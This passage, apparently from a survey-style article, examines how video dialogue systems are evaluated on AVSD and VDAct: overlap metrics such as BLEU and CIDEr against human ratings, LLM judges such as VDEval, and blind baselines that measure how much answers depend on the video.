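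The replies came from two versions of VideoLLaMA2, an openly available model that answers questions about videos. The frozen version is the model as its developers released it, and the fine-tuned version had further training on VDAct conversations. The table gives the tau-b correlation between each metric and the human ratings.

| Metric | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.26 | 0.34 |
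| ROUGE | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| METEOR | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| SPICE | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| BERTScore | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| BARTScore | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| LLM-Rel | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| LAVE | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| VDEval | 0.72 | 0.74 |

BARTScore, like BERTScore, uses a language model to compare two texts. The last three metrics are model judges, and Imrattanatrai and colleagues designed one of them, VDEval. Their comparison leaves out CIDEr, the overlap metric that did best in the tenth challenge.

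Tau-b exaggerates the gap somewhat, because BLEU can give almost every reply a different score, while the annotators had only three ratings to choose from. If a third of the replies received each rating, a metric with no ties would reach a tau-b of at most √(2/3), or about 0.82, even if it never scored a worse reply above a better one. VDEval and LAVE use the same three-point scale as the annotators, so they can reach 1. Dividing by 0.82 raises BLEU's tau-b from 0.34 to 0.41 and METEOR's from 0.43 to 0.52, both still far below VDEval's 0.74.

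The next table contains three replies, printed by Imrattanatrai and colleagues, that show what goes wrong. All three come from the fine-tuned model in the same conversation. The BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L scores use the COCO program's formulas.

| Question | Reply | Human rating | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How does he start his activities? | He starts by walking into the bedroom and then returning to the living room. | 2 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
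| How long does he spend cleaning the TV? | He spends about 1 minute and 20 seconds cleaning the TV. | 1 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Does he recover from his fall and carry on? | Yes, he does. | 3 | 0.04 | 0.34 |

The only fully correct reply has by far the lowest BLEU-1 score. It is three words long and its reference, "Yes, somehow he does and he moves on to putting his slippers away", is 13, so the brevity penalty removes nearly all of the reply's credit. The reply about the TV is wrong by more than a minute (the reference is "About 15 seconds"), but it gets credit for "about" and "seconds". The highest-scoring reply gets much of its credit from its opening words, "He starts by walking", which also open the reference. The man in fact walks from the kitchen to the bathroom to get a towel.

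### What VDEval adds to the comparison

VDEval is a prompt for GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial language model. The prompt contains the question, the reference, the reply, a summary of the video and the earlier turns of the conversation. Each earlier turn includes the system's answer and the score and reasons VDEval gave it. The prompt also has an example conversation that shows how to score replies. The model writes its reasons before giving a rating from 1 to 3.

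GPT-4o-mini writes the summary from the simulator's record of events and never receives the video. The record lists each action, the object involved and the object's state. A program turns the record into sentences ("He closes the door. The door is CLOSED."), and GPT-4o-mini condenses these sentences. Real camera footage has no such record, so someone would have to write one first.

Imrattanatrai and colleagues tested the judge with and without the summary and the earlier turns:

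| What the judge receives | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Question, reference and reply | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| The same, plus the video summary | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| The same, plus the earlier turns | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| The same, plus both | 0.72 | 0.74 |

The additions help, and the full version's lead over the best existing metric is statistically significant for both systems. But most of the improvement over METEOR already appears in the top row, where the judge's only information about the video is the reference. There, agreement with human raters rises from METEOR's 0.31 to 0.67 for the frozen model and from 0.43 to 0.70 for the fine-tuned one. LAVE, which also receives only the question, the reference and the reply, does about as well.

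On VDAct, overlap metrics disagree with people mostly because they compare the reply with the reference badly. Their formulas also leave out the image, but this explains only a small part of the disagreement. A reader who knew nothing about the video could tell that "Yes, he does" agrees with a longer sentence beginning with "Yes", and that 80 seconds is not "about 15". However, the annotators could see the reference too. If they had judged from the video alone, metrics that depend on the reference might have agreed with them less, and the summary might have mattered more.

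The summary can help when the reference is too narrow. When asked where the man got a book, the frozen model answered that he got it from the shelf in the living room. The reference was "The bookcase." LAVE marked the reply as incorrect because the reference did not mention a living room. VDEval gave the reply a score of 3 because the summary mentioned both the bookshelf and the room.

But the summary can also lead VDEval to disregard a good reference. In another conversation, the question was what an artwork in the bedroom showed, and the reference was the Mona Lisa. The model replied that it could not determine this. The summary didn't identify the picture either, so VDEval rated the reply as accurate and gave it full marks. LAVE, which had only the reference, correctly gave it 1. Condensing the summary also mattered, since adding the program's raw sentences to the earlier turns slightly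 lowered the correlation for the fine-tuned model, from 0.73 to 0.72.

### When one system has learned the wording and another has not

The systems in the tenth challenge had all learned AVSD's style, but Imrattanatrai and colleagues compared a more varied group, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose commercial models not trained on VDAct. They report all scores from 0 to 100. No model reached a VDEval score of 50, which corresponds to an average rating of "partially correct". The number of frames is how many still images from the video the model received.

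| System | BLEU | METEOR | LAVE | VDEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2, fine-tuned, 8 frames | 11.80 | 40.87 | 41.84 | 43.13 |
| GPT-4o, 16 frames | 6.37 | 28.14 | 41.38 | 41.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 16 frames | 1.80 | 19.02 | 40.08 | 37.77 |
| VideoLLaMA2, frozen, 8 frames | 6.96 | 32.20 | 32.20 | 32.89 |

Gemini's BLEU score is about a quarter of the frozen VideoLLaMA2's, but its VDEval score is almost five points higher. GPT-4o scores slightly below the frozen VideoLLaMA2 on BLEU but more than eight points above it on VDEval. The fine-tuned VideoLLaMA2's BLEU score is nearly twice GPT-4o's, but their LAVE scores are almost the same.

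The full results cover twelve configurations. Eight are open models, four frozen and four fine-tuned. BLEU and VDEval rank 26 of the 28 pairs of open models in the same order, for a tau of 0.86, which is close to the result of the tenth challenge. The other four configurations are GPT-4o and Gemini, each with 8 or 16 frames. In the 38 pairs that include at least one of these four, BLEU and VDEval agree on 19 and disagree on 19, so BLEU predicts which configuration VDEval scores higher no better than chance.

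VDEval is an automated judge, and the annotators rated only VideoLLaMA2's replies, so no human ratings confirm that Gemini's were better. LAVE and LLM-Rel also scored Gemini with 16 frames above every frozen model, but all three judges ran on GPT-4o-mini and may share its biases. The reversal is therefore less certain than the low correlations for single replies, which were calculated directly from human ratings.

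Evidence from AVSD is mixed. *Uncovering Hidden Connections* (2023) compares a specialised model of about 550 million parameters with Video-LLaMA and Video-LLaVA, two general video models with 7 billion parameters each. The specialised model scored higher on every overlap metric, even after the general models were also fine-tuned. ChatGPT, used as a judge, rated it above the fine-tuned Video-LLaVA on questions from the seventh challenge but below it on questions from the eighth.

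Fine-tuning helps explain these results because it teaches a model how a dataset's workers write as well as what happens in their videos. VDAct's answers often begin with "he", "yes, he did" or "no, he didn't", and a model quickly picks up such habits. When Imrattanatrai and colleagues fine-tuned another open model, Video-ChatGPT, its BLEU score nearly doubled, from 4.38 to 8.64, while its VDEval score rose only from 29.6 to 35.6. If VDEval is roughly accurate, the model improved somewhat at answering correctly and much more at sounding like the references. Every overlap metric also correlated better with the annotators' ratings on the fine-tuned VideoLLaMA2's replies, which fits this explanation.

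Length matters in a similar way. Liu and colleagues split their Twitter replies by how much each differed in length from the human reply. Replies that differed by about six words or more had an average BLEU-1 score of 0.10, compared with 0.17 for the rest. The human ratings hardly differed, at 2.57 and 2.66.

A reply can lose points by being too long or too short. References in VDAct average about ten words. Against a ten-word reference, a correct 30-word reply that includes all ten words has a BLEU-1 of 0.33, and a correct three-word reply whose words all match has a BLEU-1 of 0.10. METEOR gives much more weight to recall, so with the settings used earlier and before the penalty for broken runs, the long reply would score 0.83 and the short one 0.32.

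Imrattanatrai and colleagues don't report the length of Gemini's replies, but Gemini scored low on METEOR as well as BLEU. If it had only added detail to the reference's wording, its METEOR score should have been higher. Its replies were probably either brief or worded differently from the reference, and neither would make them less accurate.

### Leaderboards in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still rank video dialogue systems by overlap scores. *V²Dial* (Abdessaied, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2025) presents a single model for conversations about images and videos, and reports the best results at the time on AVSD and VisDial, with and without fine-tuning. Wizwand's *Video Dialogue on AVSD DSTC10 (test)*, a web page that collects published results, ranks V²Dial first, with a BLEU-4 of 0.403 and a CIDEr of 1.033. VideoLLaMA2 is last, with 0.181 and 0.540.

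These scores place VideoLLaMA2 below the baseline of the tenth challenge, which scored 0.247 and 0.566. VideoLLaMA2 may be worse at answering AVSD questions, but VDAct gives reason to suspect that much of the gap comes from wording, and the page has no human ratings to test this. The page's figures also need checking against the original papers. It lists another system, DialogMCF, with a CIDEr of 0.575 and a BLEU-4 of 0.369, whereas systems in the tenth challenge with a similar BLEU-4 had a CIDEr of about 0.9.

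A second list, Wizwand's *Audio-visual QA on AVSD*, uses CIDEr alone and includes models from as late as May 2026. Two sizes of a general-purpose model, LLaVA-OV, appear both with and without training on AVSD:

| Model | CIDEr without AVSD training | CIDEr with AVSD training |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OV, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.651 | 1.176 |
| LLaVA-OV, 7 billion parameters | 0.706 | 1.249 |

Making the model 14 times as large raises its CIDEr score by 0.055 without AVSD training and by 0.073 with it. Training on AVSD raises the score by more than 0.5 at either size, so the small model with AVSD training scores far higher than the large one without it. This is weak evidence that the small model understands videos better, because CIDEr rewards the wording it learned as well as anything it learned about the videos.

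Comparisons among the trained models are safer because their conditions resemble those of the tenth challenge. The newest entry, V-LynX-7B, has a CIDEr of 1.63. It leads the trained LLaVA-OV of the same size by about as much as the whole range of scores in that challenge, from the baseline to Team 4. If the pattern of 2022 still holds, people would probably prefer V-LynX's answers too.

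## What do human ratings of visual dialogue measure?

Agreement with human ratings is evidence of visual understanding only if the ratings depend on what is in the image or video. In the three challenges that used AVSD, raters gave each reply a single score on the five-point scale, where 3 means "acceptable" and 4 means "good". In the seventh and tenth challenges, the organisers asked raters to consider whether the answer was correct, natural, informative and appropriate to the conversation. The organisers describe no rule for combining these four qualities, so each rater apparently had to decide how far to mark down a well-written but false answer.

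It is also unclear whether the raters watched the videos. Hori and colleagues write only that people rated the replies "given a dialog context". Yoshino and colleagues use the same phrase for the seventh challenge, as do Kim, Galley and colleagues (2019) in *The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge*. The organisers do say that the people who wrote the extra reference answers watched the videos. They also say that raters in the text-only Reddit track saw the last two turns of the conversation when judging relevance and a snippet of the web page when judging interest.

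The "context" in the video track may well have included the video, since correctness is hard to judge without it. But the raters may have had only the dialogue, or the dialogue and a reference answer.

### What human answers scored

The raters also scored the original human answers from AVSD. As far as the descriptions show, they knew as much about the video when scoring these answers as when scoring the systems' answers.

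| Challenge | Baseline | Best system | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 2.848 | 3.491 | 3.938 |
| Eighth | 2.885 | 3.934 | 4.000 |
| Tenth | 2.851 | 3.569 | 3.958 |

Human answers averaged about 4, or "good", so a system that answered as well as people would score about 4, not 5. Human replies in the Reddit track also averaged below 5, with 3.61 for relevance and 3.49 for interest.

Hori and colleagues report that the tenth challenge's best system reached 90.2% of human performance, which is its rating of 3.569 divided by the human answers' 3.958. This percentage overstates how close the system came to human performance, because the rating scale starts at 1. A system rated "very poor" on every reply would reach 25%, and the baseline reached 72%. The best system closed about 65% of the gap between the baseline and the human answers. In the eighth challenge, the best system closed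 94% of that gap, although it received no video.

### Did the raters respond to accuracy?

The distribution of scores is the best evidence that raters judged whether answers were correct. In the tenth challenge, most answers received either a high or a low score, with few in the middle. Hori and colleagues attribute this pattern to raters generally giving correct answers high scores and incorrect ones low scores. Ratings of chatbots that answered customer-service messages on Twitter, where a reply is less often simply right or wrong, had spread fairly smoothly across the same range.

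The explanation is plausible, but the organisers reported no separate measure of correctness that could test it, and other faults could also produce a low hump. Of three bad replies from the baseline, only the fluent but false claim that a man doesn't close a cabinet door requires the rater to know what happened in the video. Anyone would mark down the garbled "he just stands there the plate". A rater who had read only the dialogue could also see that "yes, they are in the living room" misses the point of a question about whether two people are both visible at the start.

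A comparison between challenges gives some further evidence that the raters could check facts. Systems in the eighth challenge could use written descriptions of the videos, and the best one scored within 0.07 points of the human answers. When the organisers withheld the descriptions in the tenth, the gap grew to 0.39. Worse English is an unlikely cause, because one of the two systems that practically tied for first place in the tenth used GPT-2, the same language model as the eighth challenge's winner. If the raters had been unable to check facts, a system could have invented plausible details without losing many points. However, the test questions changed between the two challenges, and the raters may have changed too.

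Even if the ratings depended mostly on accuracy, an average rating can't be converted into a percentage of correct answers. If raters had used only 1 and 5, an average of 3.958 would mean that 26% of the human answers were "very poor", a surprisingly high error rate for people who had watched the clip. More likely, many true answers got a 3 or a 4 because they were vague, short or awkward.

### How well can people judge an answer without the picture?

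If the AVSD raters did not watch the videos, their situation was one that Das and colleagues had already studied with photos. In that experiment, workers ranked the real human answer against the nine candidates to which one of the researchers' own models gave the highest probabilities. Some workers had only the question, while others also had the photo, the conversation history, or both. The experiment used 100 random photos at each of the ten rounds of a conversation, with three people per task.

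| What people had | Real answer ranked first | Real answer in top five | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 25.1% | 67.4% | 4.19 |
| Question and history | 30.3% | 70.5% | 3.91 |
| Question and photo | 46.1% | 82.5% | 2.92 |
| Question, history and photo | 48.0% | 83.8% | 2.83 |
| Random guessing | 10% | 50% | 5.50 |

The photo helped much more than the history did. It raised the share of real answers that people ranked first by 21 percentage points when they didn't have the history, and by 18 points when they did. The history added 5 points without the photo and only 2 with it, partly because the two contain some of the same information. Participants reported that earlier answers helped them picture the scene, so they could rule out some candidates.

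But people who had only the question and the history still beat guessing by 20 points, just over half the 38-point gain of people who also saw the image. A rater who sees only the dialogue would therefore probably notice some false answers and miss many others. The size of the effect may differ for AVSD, where raters judged one reply at a time and the questions were about events.

Participants had to pick the answer that one particular person had typed from a list that also included nine others chosen to be likely. If the photo shows a sunny day, "yes" and "yes it is" are both true, but only one can be the answer that person typed. People could therefore understand a photo and still pick the wrong answer, so the 48% doesn't mean that they misunderstood more than half of the photos. Participants said that the history also helped by revealing the answerer's style, which has nothing to do with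 the photo.

Das and colleagues gave their models the same ten candidate answers that people ranked, and concluded that people without the photo outperformed the best model with it. People did place the real answer in their top five more often (70.5% compared with 69.4%), but the model ranked it first more often (36.9% compared with 30.3%) and gave it a better average rank (3.48 compared with 3.91). The model may have been better at predicting which wording people use, so these results don't show who understood the scenes better.

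### How a single score can hide false answers

Even raters who watch the video can give a false reply a respectable score if they also have to reward good writing. In an invented example, System A writes well and is right 60% of the time, while System B writes clumsily and is right 80% of the time. Raters score each reply from 1 to 5 on the four qualities from the AVSD instructions. A true reply gets 5 for correctness and a false one gets 1. Every reply from A gets 5 for naturalness, 4 for informativeness and 4 for appropriateness, while every reply from B gets 3, 3 and 4 for the same three qualities.

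| | Correctness | Average of the other three | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A (60% true) | 3.40 | 4.33 | 4.10 |
| System B (80% true) | 4.20 | 3.33 | 3.55 |

With equal weights, A scores more than half a point higher than B, although it gives twice as many false replies. A's false replies score 3.5 each, between "acceptable" and "good", while B's true replies score only 3.75. B scores higher on correctness alone, and this separate score makes A's false replies obvious.

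The result depends on how much weight correctness gets. If that weight is w and the other three qualities share the rest, B's lead over A is

0.8w − 1.0(1 − w)

which is positive when w is above about 0.56. A false reply also loses 4w points compared with an otherwise identical true one. At equal weights this is one point, which is too little to produce two distinct humps. At w = 0.75 it is three points. The AVSD raters therefore probably gave correctness most of the weight, if correctness did cause the humps.

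Large differences between the systems in the tenth challenge are therefore fairly safe to attribute to accuracy, but small ones are not. Team 5's best system scored 0.138 points higher than Team 2's, and a single score can't show whether accuracy or style explains the gap. If a false answer lowers the rating by three points, Team 5 would only need to get about one more answer in 20 right. Style alone would also explain the gap if raters gave Team 2 a 4 instead of a 5 for one answer in seven.

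### Separate scales, and how far raters agree

*TikTalk* (Lin, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of about 38,000 videos from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, with comments and replies that users posted below them. Three annotators rated each model's replies in 100 conversations from 1 to 5, separately for sensibleness, specificity, relevance to the video and overall quality. The table shows five of the eight models.

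| Model | What it received | Sensible | Specific | Relevant to video | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livebot | Text and video | 2.29 | 1.03 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| ChatGLM-6B | Text only | 2.87 | 2.12 | 2.07 | 2.36 |
| BLIP-2 | Text and one frame | 2.66 | 2.25 | 2.03 | 2.33 |
| BLIP-2 | Text and several frames | 2.79 | 2.43 | 2.14 | 2.48 |
| Maria+C³KG | Text, video and a knowledge base | 3.29 | 2.41 | 2.31 | 2.71 |

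The separate scales make it easy to see why Livebot scored only 1.68 overall. It produced replies such as "Me too" and "Haha, that's hilarious", which make some sense in many conversations but are specific to none, and its specificity score was 1.03.

Annotators may not judge each scale independently, however. Ranking the eight models by relevance to the video and by overall quality puts 26 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order, with one tie and one reversal. Better models may be better at everything, but annotators who like a reply may also rate it higher on every scale.

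Relevance is also different from accuracy. The claim that the man leaves the cabinet open would deserve a high relevance score because it is about the video, even though it is false. Lin's scale suits casual comments, which are often jokes or opinions that can't be true or false. Visual question answering needs a scale for correctness, like the one VDAct's annotators used in 2025 after checking replies against the video.

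Lin and colleagues measured agreement between their annotators with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of raters who gave a reply the same score, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often raters used each score. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Lin and colleagues obtained 0.52, which would mean that two raters gave the same score 64% of the time if chance agreement was 25%. Their evaluation has only one kappa for all the criteria, so we can't tell whether raters agreed as well about relevance to the video as about the other criteria.

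Agreement was lower in the Reddit track of the seventh challenge. Yoshino and colleagues report a kappa of 0.39 for relevance and 0.38 for interest, even after replacing careless raters and merging the five scores into three. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because kappa depends on the number of categories and treats a 4 against a 5 the same as a 1 against a 5. The overviews of the AVSD challenges give no kappa for the video track. Random disagreement matters little for a system's average over many replies, but it limits how closely any metric can match the ratings of single replies.

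### True answers that don't come from the video

A rater who watches the video and has a separate scale for correctness can establish whether a reply is visually accurate, but not whether it depended on the video, because the rater sees only the finished reply. The *TikTalk* results come close to demonstrating this directly. The BLIP-2 models used the same fine-tuned ChatGLM-6B to write their replies, with a component added to pass it information from the video. Annotators gave ChatGLM-6B 2.07 for relevance to the video when it received no video, 2.03 when BLIP-2 supplied one frame, and 2.14 when it supplied several. With 100 conversations, differences this small may be chance, but the ratings clearly did not show which model had received no video.

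The organisers of the tenth AVSD challenge tried to check what systems based their answers on by requiring them to output a supporting time span from the video with each answer. People marked the parts of each video that supported the human answer. Hori and colleagues scored the match by intersection over union, which is the time the two spans share divided by the total time they cover together. If a person marks seconds 10 to 20 and the system outputs seconds 15 to 25, the score is 5/15, or 0.33.

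Team 3 scored highest on this test, with 0.516 and 0.544 on two versions of the measure, compared with 0.361 and 0.380 for the baseline. But it found its time spans with a separate, publicly available network, while its answers came from GPT-2. A correct span therefore shows that the system could locate the relevant moment, but doesn't show that it used that moment to answer. When the correct answer to a question about pets is "no", the evidence is the whole video, so a system that always answered "no" and selected the whole video would get full marks for both the answer and the time span.

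## Can a system that sees nothing score well?

The simplest way to test whether a system's replies depend on the picture is to take the picture away. A blind baseline is the score of a system that answers the same questions without the image or video. The visual gain is the difference between the two scores:

visual gain = score with the image − score without it

The score can be CIDEr, a human rating or the percentage of correct answers. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) calls the same quantity "image contribution", and *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026) calls it "video-dependence gain".

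An evaluator can get the blind score by withholding the image from a trained model at test time, or by training a separate model without images. Withholding the image shows how a particular model behaves without its usual input, while training a separate model shows how many answers a model can learn to produce from text alone. Researchers working on AVSD mostly trained separate models, whereas studies of today's general-purpose models mostly withhold the image.

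### A model that read only the question

In *A Simple Baseline for Audio-Visual Scene-Aware Dialog*, Schwartz, Schwing and Hazan (2019) built a series of small neural networks for AVSD to find out what each input added. The simplest received only the current question, yet it scored higher than the published baseline, which also received the video, sound and dialogue history.

| What the model received | CIDEr |
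|---|---|
| Published baseline: question, history, video, sound | 0.766 |
| Question | 0.815 |
| Question, history | 0.843 |
| Question, history, video frames | 0.869 |
| Question, history, video frames, sound | 0.874 |
| Full model: the same inputs, with attention | 0.941 |

Attention lets a network give more weight to some parts of a frame, or some words of a question, than to others. It accounts for much of the 0.126 difference between the question-only model and the full one, so not all of that difference comes from visual input. In a closer comparison, between two models that both had attention and the dialogue history, adding video frames raised CIDEr from 0.861 to 0.908, a gain of 0.047.

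Schwartz and colleagues attributed the high blind score partly to the similarity of AVSD clips. A common question is how many people are in the video, and the answer is often one. Asking whether the scene is indoors is nearly pointless, because the Charades clips focus on indoor activities. Some questions also contain their own answer. The reply to "this person is standing in a kitchen correct?" was "yes he is in the kitchen", which a system can produce by turning the question into a statement.

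On one question about the colour of a pillow, only the full model was right. The other versions said white, the most common pillow colour. Schwartz and colleagues also blamed the metrics, which they said emphasise sentence structure over correctness.

Even the visual gain on AVSD is weak evidence that the model understands events. A version of the full model given one frame instead of four scored 0.919, only 0.022 less. One frame can show a room and the people in it, but not the order in which they do things.

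The written descriptions in AVSD helped more than the video did. *From FiLM to Video* (Nguyen, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) describes the system that came second in the seventh challenge and reports scores for versions with and without video and sound. All versions could use the Charades script, and some could also use the questioner's summary.

| | CIDEr without video | CIDEr with video | Visual gain |
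|---|---|---|---|
| Without the summary | 0.851 | 0.843 | −0.008 |
| With the summary | 0.920 | 0.997 | +0.077 |

The summary added 0.154 to the version with video, twice the largest gain from video. Nguyen and colleagues had expected the summary to help a lot. They tuned each version separately, so the small negative gain is probably noise. They also noted that the models in *Visual Dialog* performed about equally well with and without the photo.

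### The best-rated system of the eighth challenge

*Bridging Text and Video* describes a system built on GPT-2, a language model already trained on large amounts of text. The team trained versions of it on AVSD with and without video and entered both in the eighth challenge.

| What the model received | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and descriptions | 0.442 | 1.231 | 3.934 |
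| Dialogue, descriptions, video, sound | 0.447 | 1.226 | 3.895 |
| Dialogue, video, sound | 0.387 | 1.022 | – |
| Human answers | – | – | 4.000 |

The version without video received the highest human rating of any entry. The version with video scored 0.005 lower on CIDEr and 0.039 lower on the human rating. These differences are too small to show that video hurt performance, but they give no sign that it helped.

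However, this blind system had plenty of information about the video, because it read both the script and the questioner's summary. In one example, the script describes a woman in a hallway who takes off her slippers, climbs on a chair and starts "doing something with the ceiling light". The last question is what she is doing, and the human answer is "she is standing on a stool doing something with the ceiling light".

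The answerer had read the script, which probably explains why the answer repeats a phrase from it. The summary mentions the stool. A model given both texts can therefore answer accurately in nearly the same words as the reference. Its high CIDEr score and high rating may both be deserved, but they are not evidence that it understood the video, because its replies would have been the same if someone had swapped the clip and kept the descriptions.

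Removing the descriptions lowered CIDEr by 0.204, while removing the video didn't lower any score. The team didn't report a version with both removed, so we don't know how much of the 1.022 that remained without descriptions came from the video and how much from the question and the earlier human answers.

On the seventh challenge's questions, the same comparison gave a visual gain of 0.021 (1.261 to 1.282), and *Bridging Text and Video* presented this as a sign that its video-understanding method was effective. The gain disappeared on the next set of questions, which is a good reason to distrust small gains on a single test set.

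### After the ban on descriptions

The organisers of the tenth challenge responded by withholding the descriptions at test time. Hori and colleagues pointed out that the best BLEU-4 score in the eighth challenge was 12% lower without them. There was also a practical reason to withhold them: captions don't exist before a real conversation starts, as one of the two top-rated teams wrote in *Audio Visual Scene-Aware Dialog Generation with Transformer-based Video Representations* (2022).

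The best system's rating fell from 98.4% of the human rating in the eighth challenge to 90.2% in the tenth, which Hori and colleagues attributed to the more realistic task. The ban on descriptions applied only to testing, and two teams still used them in training. They trained a "teacher" model with access to the descriptions, then trained a "student" model without access to imitate the teacher.

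The ban also left systems with other text, namely the question and the human answers to earlier questions. Every system in the organisers' overview used video, so there is no score from a blind system to compare with the winner's.

In *Video Dialog as Conversation about Objects Living in Space-Time*, Pham, Le and colleagues (2022) tried to remove the guessable questions. They trained an earlier AVSD model without video or sound and kept only the questions on which its BLEU-4 was below 0.05. This left 8,782 questions from the seventh challenge's test data. The scores of their system, COST, fell less on this subset than those of its main competitor.

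The idea is sound, but BLEU-4 is a poor filter because a correct "yes" scores close to zero against a longer reference. So a question stays in the subset even if the blind model guessed it correctly with a short answer.

### Current models without the picture

Today's multimodal models bring far more general knowledge to a blind test than a small network trained on AVSD. Most recent studies use separate questions instead of dialogues, and score the percentage of correct answers. *Video-Index* (2026) reports accuracy on many public video tests with no video, with one frame and with 32 frames. Six of them show how much the results vary:

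| Test | No video | One frame | 32 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 56.7 | 56.7 | 70.2 |
| Q-Bench-Video | 48.1 | 63.2 | 72.6 |
| Video-MME-v2 | 29.3 | 28.0 | 36.4 |
| MMSI-Video-Bench | 28.7 | 30.7 | 28.3 |
| Video-TT | 40.0 | 40.0 | 60.7 |
| Video-MMMU | 56.2 | 59.2 | 70.5 |

On Video-MME, a single frame adds nothing to the score, but 32 frames add 13.5 points. On Q-Bench-Video, one frame provides most of the gain. The new version of Video-MME is much harder to answer without the video than the old one, but seeing the video also adds less, at 7.1 points. A low blind score can therefore mean that a test is hard with or without the video.

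The gain from video also depends on the model. Four leading models scored between 82% and 85% on *DementiaCare-Bench* from text alone, and adding video frames changed their scores by between −1.8 and +0.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.7% both with and without video. Keye-VL-8B scored only 62.5% from text and gained 12.5 points with video, apparently because it needed the frames for answers that stronger models could work out from the wording.

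Scores with and without images can even rank models in opposite orders. Asadi and colleagues report three models' scores without images on MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions with four options each. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the three without images, at 49.6%, and the worst with them, at 68.0%. Gemini 3 Pro was the worst without images, at 44.6%, and the best with them, at 81.0%. Images raised its score by 36 points, about twice the gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

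Images also matter a lot on some other tests. In *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean test covering many academic subjects, Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 45.2% to 20.4% without the images. The models in *HumanVQA* (2026) all scored between 49% and 60% without the image and between 57% and 94% with it, so most of the difference between them comes from how they use the image.

Multiple-choice questions are easier to guess than the open-ended questions in a dialogue. Without the video, six models scored only 1% to 11% on the open-ended questions in *Moment-Video* (2026), which ask about details such as brief actions and how often an event occurs. This is only partly reassuring for AVSD, where most questions have a yes or no answer and so are easier to guess.

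Two studies are closer to dialogue. The first, *Latent Multimodal Memory Reasoning* (2026), presents a system that answers questions from a memory of earlier dialogue and images. Without its visual memory, its BLEU-1 fell from 74.8 to 68.5, and its score from a model judge fell from 87.4 to 79.6. So an overlap score can fall when a system loses access to the images. The loss is probably easier to detect here because 63% of the full system's answers matched the reference exactly, which leaves little room for differences in wording.

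*GroupToM-Bench* (2026) contains questions about group conversations, which come with images and a transcript. Without the images, GPT-4o lost 1.9 points on average. The paper interprets this as severe visual blindness, but people lost only 4.0 points, so the images can't have mattered much. By comparison, people ranking candidate answers to VisDial questions lost 18 points when they had the dialogue history but no photo. A small drop without images is better evidence that a model makes little use of them when people's scores drop a lot on the same questions.

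### Refusals, prompts and training

Models often refuse to answer a question about a missing image, which is the right response but lowers their blind score. Video-MME's developers reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored below 15% without video, worse than random guessing among four options. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) found 41.4% for the same model and attributed the difference to small changes in the prompt that turned refusals into answers. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), GPT-5.5 returned an empty response to 79% of the questions when the image was missing. Counting these responses as errors would make the gain from seeing the image look larger than it is.

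An evaluator who only asks a model to guess without the image may underestimate how well it can score from the text alone. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 questions without images, either asking as if the image were there or saying it was missing and asking for the best guess. Accuracy was lower on all three tests when the model was asked to guess. They suggest that a model behaving as if it had an image uses patterns it otherwise wouldn't, though their experiments don't establish the mechanism.

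Prompting a model also can't show what it could learn from a dataset. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, split a test into five parts, trained a text-only model on the questions and answers from four, and scored it on the fifth, repeating this until every part had a score. On VSI-Bench, a test about the layout of rooms in videos, the model's score rose from 24.7 to 42.7 after training. The answer to more than half of the test's counting questions is "2". Similarly, many AVSD clips show one person.

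On MMMU, the same training made almost no difference (34.2 to 33.6), yet GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without seeing the images. Brown and colleagues conclude that models that succeed on MMMU without images mostly use knowledge they already have, while VSI-Bench has patterns that a model can learn in training.

This matters for AVSD because systems usually train on dialogues from the same source as the test. Brown and colleagues trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 questions made with VSI-Bench's templates:

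| LLaVA-Video-7B | With video | Without video | Visual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| After training | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |

The score with video rose by 20.4 points, but the blind score rose by 18.8, so the increase is little evidence of a better understanding of space. Testing blind versions of the AVSD models whose CIDEr scores rose sharply after training would show how much of that increase came from the videos.

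Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on ReXVQA's public questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On the held-out questions, it outperformed every leading multimodal model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

### Correcting for luck

Some blind answers are right by chance, so the ratio of blind to sighted accuracy overstates how much a model can do without the image. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, subtract the chance score c from both:

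blind retention = (blind accuracy − c) / (accuracy with the image − c)

GPT-5.1 scored 47.9% on MMMU-Pro without images and 76.0% with them, a plain ratio of 0.63. With four options, c is 25%, so the corrected ratio is 22.9/51.0, or 0.45. The correction can also change how tests compare. Two tests in the study by Ye and colleagues had similar plain ratios, 0.83 and 0.85, but corrected ratios of 0.27 and 0.66. Asadi and colleagues found that leading models keep 70–80% of their accuracy without images, but that figure is a plain ratio, so it includes some lucky guesses.

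Luck also complicates the removal of guessable questions. Asadi and colleagues' B-Clean filter deletes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image, even by chance. With three models, it cut MMMU-Pro from 1,730 questions to 428. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 76.0% to 67.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 68%, which put Gemini ahead.

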